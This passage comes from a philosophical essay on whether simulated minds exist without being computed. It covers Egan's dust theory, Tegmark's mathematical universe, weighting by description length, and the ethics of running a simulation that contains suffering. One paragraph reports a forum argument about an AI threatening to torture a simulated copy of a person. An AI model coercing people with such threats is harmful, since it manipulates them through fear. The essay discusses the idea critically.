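So far this is a triviality argument, and a functionalist can answer it with the conditions that exclude Putnam's rock. The lack of a sharp cutoff doesn't help Moravec much, because there is no sharp cutoff between short and tall people either. But he has a further argument that doesn't depend on the rock. If the table can supply the whole computation, the thing it interprets can shrink to nothing, and he asks in what sense the simulated world then exists. One could answer that it doesn't, but Moravec says it never needed a machine. He follows Plato, who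 thought mathematical objects were as real as physical ones. On his view, the abstract relations that make up a mind exist by themselves, and a brain, a robot or a book describing the mind is "just a way of peeking at them".

### Dust

The novelist Greg Egan explored almost the same idea in *Permutation City* (1994). His character Paul Durham runs a software copy of himself and computes its mental states out of order, but the copy notices nothing unusual. Durham concludes that the states of a mind could be scattered through space and time like dust, and that the mind would still find itself in them. He persuades wealthy people who exist as software to invest in a simulated universe, runs it for a minute or two and deletes it, expecting it to continue without a computer.

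*Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that nobody could calculate the copy's last state, including its memories of the preceding ten seconds, without first calculating the states that led to it. In his FAQ *The Dust Theory*, Egan agrees that such a shortcut is almost certainly impossible and says he wanted a simple way to dramatize the idea. In a version that could work, Durham would first calculate the ten seconds in some obscure code and then produce the states in ordinary code in any order. Egan also admits that the experiments prove nothing, since the copy's starting state determines what it will report at the end.

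The workable version is worse for Durham's theory because the calculation in obscure code already runs the copy, with all the connections between states that a functionalist could require. The copy's experiences could occur during that calculation, and the scrambled states that follow would only play it back.

Some readers told Egan that a series of states can't be conscious unless each one really causes the next. He replied that, according to dust theory, causality is nothing more than the correlations between states. But even a philosopher who thinks causes are only regular patterns needs the pattern to hold generally. If you toss five coins 10,000 times, each of the 32 possible rows turns up about 300 times. You can pick out 00100, 01010 and 10001 in that order, which follow the five-cell machine's rule. You could just as easily pick out 00100, 11111 and 00000, which break it. Whatever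 row the coins have just produced, every row is equally likely to come next, so the correlation comes from the person choosing the rows.

A contributor to the forum thread *getting over dust theory* adds that the theory assumes an experience can belong to a single instant, but even the briefest experience seems to last between 0.025 and 0.25 seconds. Durham could use bigger grains of dust, each containing a quarter of a second of brain activity, but each grain would then need an ordinary working brain inside it, so random dust would not be enough.

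### Tegmark's memory stick

The best-known version of the view comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he defines a mathematical structure as a set of abstract entities with relations between them. In the five-cell machine, for example, the entities are the 32 rows, and the relation links each row to its successor. Tegmark's hypothesis is that the physical world is a mathematical structure, rather than something that a structure describes. To explain why only some structures would exist physically, he proposes that they all do, because mathematical and physical existence are the same.

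He doesn't mean that everything imaginable exists. "God created Adam and Eve", for example, depends on meanings that nobody has defined. Without them, the sentence describes only a set of three elements and a relation that links the first to the other two.

Tegmark applies this to simulations. Relativity lets us treat the universe as a four-dimensional object, with time as one of the dimensions. A computer could therefore store the whole object rather than compute it moment by moment, which people usually assume is necessary. The laws of physics compress the data so well that the description might fit on a memory stick, with no processor involved. Tegmark argues that it would be absurd if the stick's existence affected whether the universe it describes is real.

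*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) objects that the string "0", like the blank disk, could specify any universe in some language, and that each language must be specified in another, without end. This is a good objection to the view that the stick brings a universe into existence. Tegmark can accept it, because on his view the stick does nothing, and a structure isn't written in a language.

A shorter argument for the same conclusion uses no physics. Suppose a computer simulates ten minutes of your mental life, and at each step its memory holds a very long number. If you would still have the same experiences when a recording of those numbers was played back, or when they were only written down, then perhaps the first number is enough, since it and the program's rule determine the rest. That number exists even if nobody writes it down, so your experiences would need no computer, disk or paper.

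The forum post *The mathematical universe* makes a similar argument about the number of computers. It argues that if people in a simulated universe would feel just as real whether one computer or a hundred ran the simulation, there is no reason they shouldn't feel as real when no computer runs it. A processor has no special instruction that makes things exist or feel, so on this view running the program only lets somebody notice facts that were already true.

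A functionalist could reasonably have stopped following the argument earlier, particularly at the disk, where the states no longer produce one another. The step from one computer to none also doesn't follow from the step from a hundred to one. A symphony lasts forty minutes whether one orchestra or a hundred play it, but there is no music if no orchestra plays it. The lack of a special instruction proves little too, since running a program warms a processor even though no processor has an instruction to get warm.

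### From a possible machine to a real toothache

All these arguments need a step from one statement to another:

1. There is a possible machine on which this program leads to a toothache.
2. Somebody has a toothache.

If a brain with a toothache has an equivalent program, combining a storm with a key is enough to prove the first statement. The second doesn't follow, because an existence proof in mathematics shows that something fits a definition. Such a proof can show that the five-cell rule links 01010 to 10001, but this is a relation between two rows, whereas a toothache is an event. To get from the first statement to the second, Moravec relies on his Platonism, Durham on his claim about causality, and the shorter arguments on the assumption that carrying out a calculation only reveals what is already there.

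Tegmark has a direct reply to the objection that nothing can happen in a mathematical structure. If our world is such a structure, then our toothaches are also relations between its elements, and they count as events because one of the structure's dimensions is time. A toothache in an unrun simulation would have a date in its own world, though not in ours. This answers the objection, provided that our world is a mathematical structure.

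He argues for that from the premise that an external reality exists completely independently of humans. Such a reality must have a description free of human concepts, which he takes to be a mathematical structure. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), which examines the argument as Tegmark presents it in a later book, accepts the premise and agrees that reality must have an objective description. However, it concludes only that the world instantiates a structure, meaning that it has the structure's pattern. For example, a chessboard instantiates an eight-by-eight grid but is also made of wood.

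Tegmark could ask what the wood adds once we have described every relation among its particles. Immanuel Kant made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he observed that a hundred real thalers contain no more coins than a hundred possible ones, so existence isn't a further item in the description. But he also observed that he has more money if the thalers are real. So a complete description that fits both cases doesn't show that the cases are the same.

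If unrun structures contain no experiences, nobody in them feels certain of being real. You therefore can't dismiss your own certainty as evidence that you are in more than a structure by saying that somebody in an unrun structure would feel just as certain. Tegmark's view may still be true, but you have to accept it before you can conclude anything from the existence of a computer that reads data as a brain.

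### Why your experience doesn't dissolve

If every possible series of experiences exists and they all count equally, yours is far more orderly than you should expect. After the rows 00100, 01010 and 10001, 32 rows could come next on a page, but only one obeys the five-cell rule. The next ten rows could be filled in 32¹⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵, and only one of those obeys the rule. A moment of human experience contains far more detail than five bits. So if you were equally likely to experience any continuation of your past, you should expect the room around you to turn to noise almost at once.

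Egan doubts dust theory because the universe has much simpler and more uniform laws than it would need merely to contain lasting observers. If every arrangement with such observers were real, he thinks, those with chaotic surroundings would outnumber the lawful ones by billions to one. Smith (2000), in *Re: Permutation City*, presented the same doubt on a mailing list as a "very simple" probabilistic disproof of the theory. Egan takes the theory "not very seriously", although he says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He wrote the ending of *Permutation City*, in which Durham's universe collapses, to express a feeling that some deeper principle must be at work.

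Egan also reports a flaw in Durham's plan, which the mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to him. Durham starts his universe in a state that no earlier state could produce, so that anyone who traced its history back to that state would know it was the only possible history. But by a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, a grid of the kind Durham uses has a state without a predecessor only if some other states have more than one possible history. The five-cell machine has both features, in the rows 00100 and 01010.

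A defender of dust theory might say that only people with orderly experiences can doubt the theory, so anyone who doubts it will see order. Others in the forum thread reply that this sort of reasoning could explain any observation. You also see much more order than you need to be able to doubt. Your thoughts could stay coherent for the next second while the far wall turned to static.

A less extreme version of the problem concerns worlds that are almost lawful. For any universe with simple laws, there are others with the same laws plus an arbitrary exception. *The mathematical universe* gives the example of a world where the reader's head explodes on finishing the post. It tentatively suggests that most exceptions happen where nobody will see them, such as in empty space. That would help if each world had only one exception, but worlds with many exceptions are much more numerous. With 100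 places where the laws could fail, there are 100 worlds with a single failure and about 10²⁹ with exactly 50.

### Giving short descriptions more weight

The usual repair is to give each world a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of a program that describes it. A 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit description about one in a billion, so the shorter one counts for about a million times as much. Each weight is also the chance of producing that description by tossing a coin for every bit. Moravec makes the same suggestion informally. We come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456, because the longer number requires more digits to come up in the right order. Similarly, he thinks we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that could contain us.

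The weights keep worlds with exceptions from outweighing the lawful world, however many there are. Suppose it takes ten extra bits to say that a lawful world has an exception, followed by a code that specifies where it is and what happens. If every code marks its own end, a series of coin tosses can begin with only one of them, so the weights of all the codes add up to at most 1. The worlds with one exception therefore have a total of at most 1/1,024 of the lawful world's weight, and those with two have at most about a millionth.

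It is hard to say what the weights measure. Description lengths depend on the language, and the fixed amount by which they can differ between two languages may easily be enough to reverse the order of a 10-bit and a 30-bit description. The choice of language also looks very much like a free parameter, and Tegmark counted having no free parameters as an advantage of his theory.

Even with an agreed language, we need a reason why a shorter description should make a world more real, or make you more likely to be in it. Physicists who believe in many quantum worlds also give them unequal weights, but they choose the weights to match experiments. The main evidence for weighting the collection of all computations is the order in our experience, which the weights were supposed to explain. This is some evidence, since scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains something. But a person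 who believes that our world is the only one can explain the order without the weights.

### What to expect after the computer stops

The physicist Markus Müller avoids some of this by proposing, in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), that physics should predict what observers will see next rather than describe what the world contains. He presents quantum theory as an example, because it gives probabilities for what an experimenter will see, even though physicists disagree about what was there before anyone looked.

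Müller illustrates the need for such a theory with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says the only facts are that there is a person now and there will be a running computer later. Müller thinks the patient deserves an answer. Surveying previous customers wouldn't provide one, because the simulated people would say they woke up even if the originals had died and been replaced by copies with false memories.

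Müller builds his theory on two postulates, expressed in the mathematics of description length. He claims that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain (a brain that forms by chance out of random particles and lasts only a moment), however many exist. This seems to follow from a preference for short descriptions, because a future that continues the patterns in your past needs a shorter addition to the description of that past than a future that turns into noise.

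He also claims that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' lives. Again, a preference for short descriptions suggests why, since it may be simpler for the simulated laws to carry on than to stop at the arbitrary moment when somebody outside shut the simulation down. Durham's investors would then go on living after the shutdown, as they had paid to do. Moravec similarly expects our consciousness to continue after ordinary death in the simplest remaining world that can contain it, though he can't guess what that would be like.

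Nobody outside could observe such a continuation, and Müller accepts that the answer to the patient's question can only be verified privately. An operator deciding whether it is safe to turn off an inhabited simulation would therefore have to rely entirely on the argument for the postulates.

### Minds without hosts

If minds can exist without a machine to run them, most minds probably do. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) reports an argument from a forum post that if computers can simulate conscious minds, "host-less" minds should greatly outnumber both biological minds and deliberately simulated ones. Host-less minds would arise from random processes in nature or exist as parts of mathematics. You would then almost certainly be one of them, with no brain and no programmer.

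Turchin and colleagues reply that you can't prove you aren't a random mind. A random mind's conclusions would also be random, so about half of such minds would decide their world was orderly. They add that random moments might form chains that feel like continuous lives. But if your reasoning is random, you have no grounds for trusting the argument that led you to think so. Nobody can therefore rationally end up confident of being a random mind, though this doesn't prove that you have a brain.

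The argument also assumes that a kind of mind is more probable if there are more minds of that kind. If every mathematical possibility exists, there are infinitely many minds of each kind, and as Turchin and colleagues say about simulated worlds, infinities are notoriously difficult to compare. If we weight minds instead of counting them, the answer depends on the weights. If shorter descriptions get more weight, a brain that evolved in a universe with short laws may get a high weight. Turchin and colleagues suggest elsewhere that the simplest or least demanding computations that could produce an observation dominate, and conclude that illusions should be more common than real things. They point out that most people have seen many nuclear explosions in films and none in real life. But the simplest computation may not be the least demanding, since a whole universe may have a shorter description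 than a convincing fake of one room, even though it would take vastly more computation to run.

They also consider weighting each computation in proportion to the energy it uses. They argue that an imaginary division of a computer, like the one through Bostrom's copper wires, shouldn't make its mind count twice, and each half would use only half the energy. If each simulated mind used a millionth of a brain's energy and there were a billion simulated minds per brain, the simulated minds would still have a thousand times the weight. A mind that exists only as mathematics uses no energy, so it would have no weight on this measure, and the argument for host-less minds would fail.

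### What the programmer does to the people inside

Suppose a programmer is about to run a sealed simulation in which somebody will be in agony for a year. If experiences happen only when a program runs, the programmer will cause a year of agony. If every computation exists whether or not anyone runs it, the programmer's responsibility depends on what running the simulation adds.

If every computation already exists, running a program may add nothing. Moravec says that "the suffering preexists" in the Platonic worlds and that "authors merely look on". *The mathematical universe* compares running a simulation to looking in a window rather than building the house. Another forum post, *The Cacophony Hypothesis*, reaches the same conclusion from the claim that any input simulates everything under some rule. It argues that an AI's threat to torture a simulated copy of you has no force, because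 some other rule applied to the same transistors gives a copy whom the AI is rewarding. A commenter replies, much as Aaronson does about the waterfall, that you can't learn anything about a person called Alice from a pebble "interpreted" as her, because you would have to know it already to write the interpretation.

The commenter suggests testing whether a true description of the machine's states allows shorter proofs of facts about Alice. This test handles encrypted simulations better than a limit on calculation does, because a proof can begin by stating the key, however long the key would take to find. It is still doubtful as a test of whether Alice feels anything, since it measures how useful the machine is for proving things about her.

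If running a simulation adds nothing because its events exist anyway, the same should be true of hitting your neighbour, since a structure in which you hit them and one in which you don't both exist whatever you do. Moravec accepts this. He says that mistreating a person differs from a cruel choice in a video game only because it has consequences for your own future, since your choices select the world you must then live in. On his account, people who keep suffering individuals in a sealed simulation, or even a secure physical enclosure, aren't necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. The dangers he mentions are that the experience might warp the viewers and that tortured minds might escape into data networks. If a theory implies that the only thing wrong with a secret torture chamber is the risk to people outside it, the theory is mistaken somewhere, because it is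 much more certain that the chamber is wrong than that Platonism is true.

One could also accept the Platonist view that every computation exists and still think it matters which ones we run. A commenter on *The mathematical universe* points out that a simulation is part of the world that contains its computer, and that people can care about what happens in their own world. If so, the programmer has a reason not to run machines that simulate agony, whatever exists elsewhere.

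Alternatively, running the simulation may add weight to suffering that already exists. If weight depends on description length, a run gives the experiences a second description, which specifies our universe and then the computer's location. Suppose describing the simulated world directly takes 1,000 bits, while describing it through our universe takes 5,000. The run then adds only 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the weight the world already had. But if the simulation uses a brain scan and millions of lines of software, locating the computer may take far fewer bits than describing the scan and software directly, in which case the run would supply nearly all the weight.

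This makes the programmer's guilt depend on the length of the starting program, which seems irrelevant. Growing a suffering population from a few simple rules would be almost harmless, while simulating one scanned person in pain would be serious. Egan condemns a case much closer to the first. His main regret about *Permutation City* is that it treats evolving intelligent life in a simulated world uncritically. He now thinks that anyone who did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way, and that reason applies however long the starting program is.

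The paper *how the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* lists, among possible objections to its argument, that simulated people matter less "due to a bigger Kolmogorov penalty". Applied consistently, such a penalty would also make one hospital patient's pain count half as much as another's if the first patient's bed took one more bit to locate. Weighting people by the energy their computation uses avoids this. Running a program would then add real suffering, but a less efficient computer would add more of it. In Bostrom's view, running a program twice produces the experience twice, which gives the programmer a simpler reason to stop.

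A third possibility is that running a simulation matters only because it lets us interact with the people inside. *The mathematical universe* proposes that we should start caring about simulated people's feelings once we affect them in ways other than choosing how the simulation begins. From then on, they and we belong to a single structure. On this view, a programmer who can send in a painkiller should do so.

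But this rule lets the programmer avoid all responsibility by removing the controls before pressing start. The programmer in our example does the harm by choosing how the simulation begins, and the rule exempts that choice. Throwing away the key first doesn't usually excuse locking someone in a burning building. It is also unclear what the painkiller would achieve if every computation exists, since the version in which nobody sends it exists too. Egan's readers asked why his characters pursue their goals if the same events happen to some version of them regardless. He answered only that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story.

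*The Cacophony Hypothesis* recognizes that if simulated people can suffer and we treat them as though they can't, the consequences could be extreme, while showing too much respect to software has fewer drawbacks. This gives the programmer a strong reason not to run the simulation, even though Moravec may be right that the year of agony already exists.
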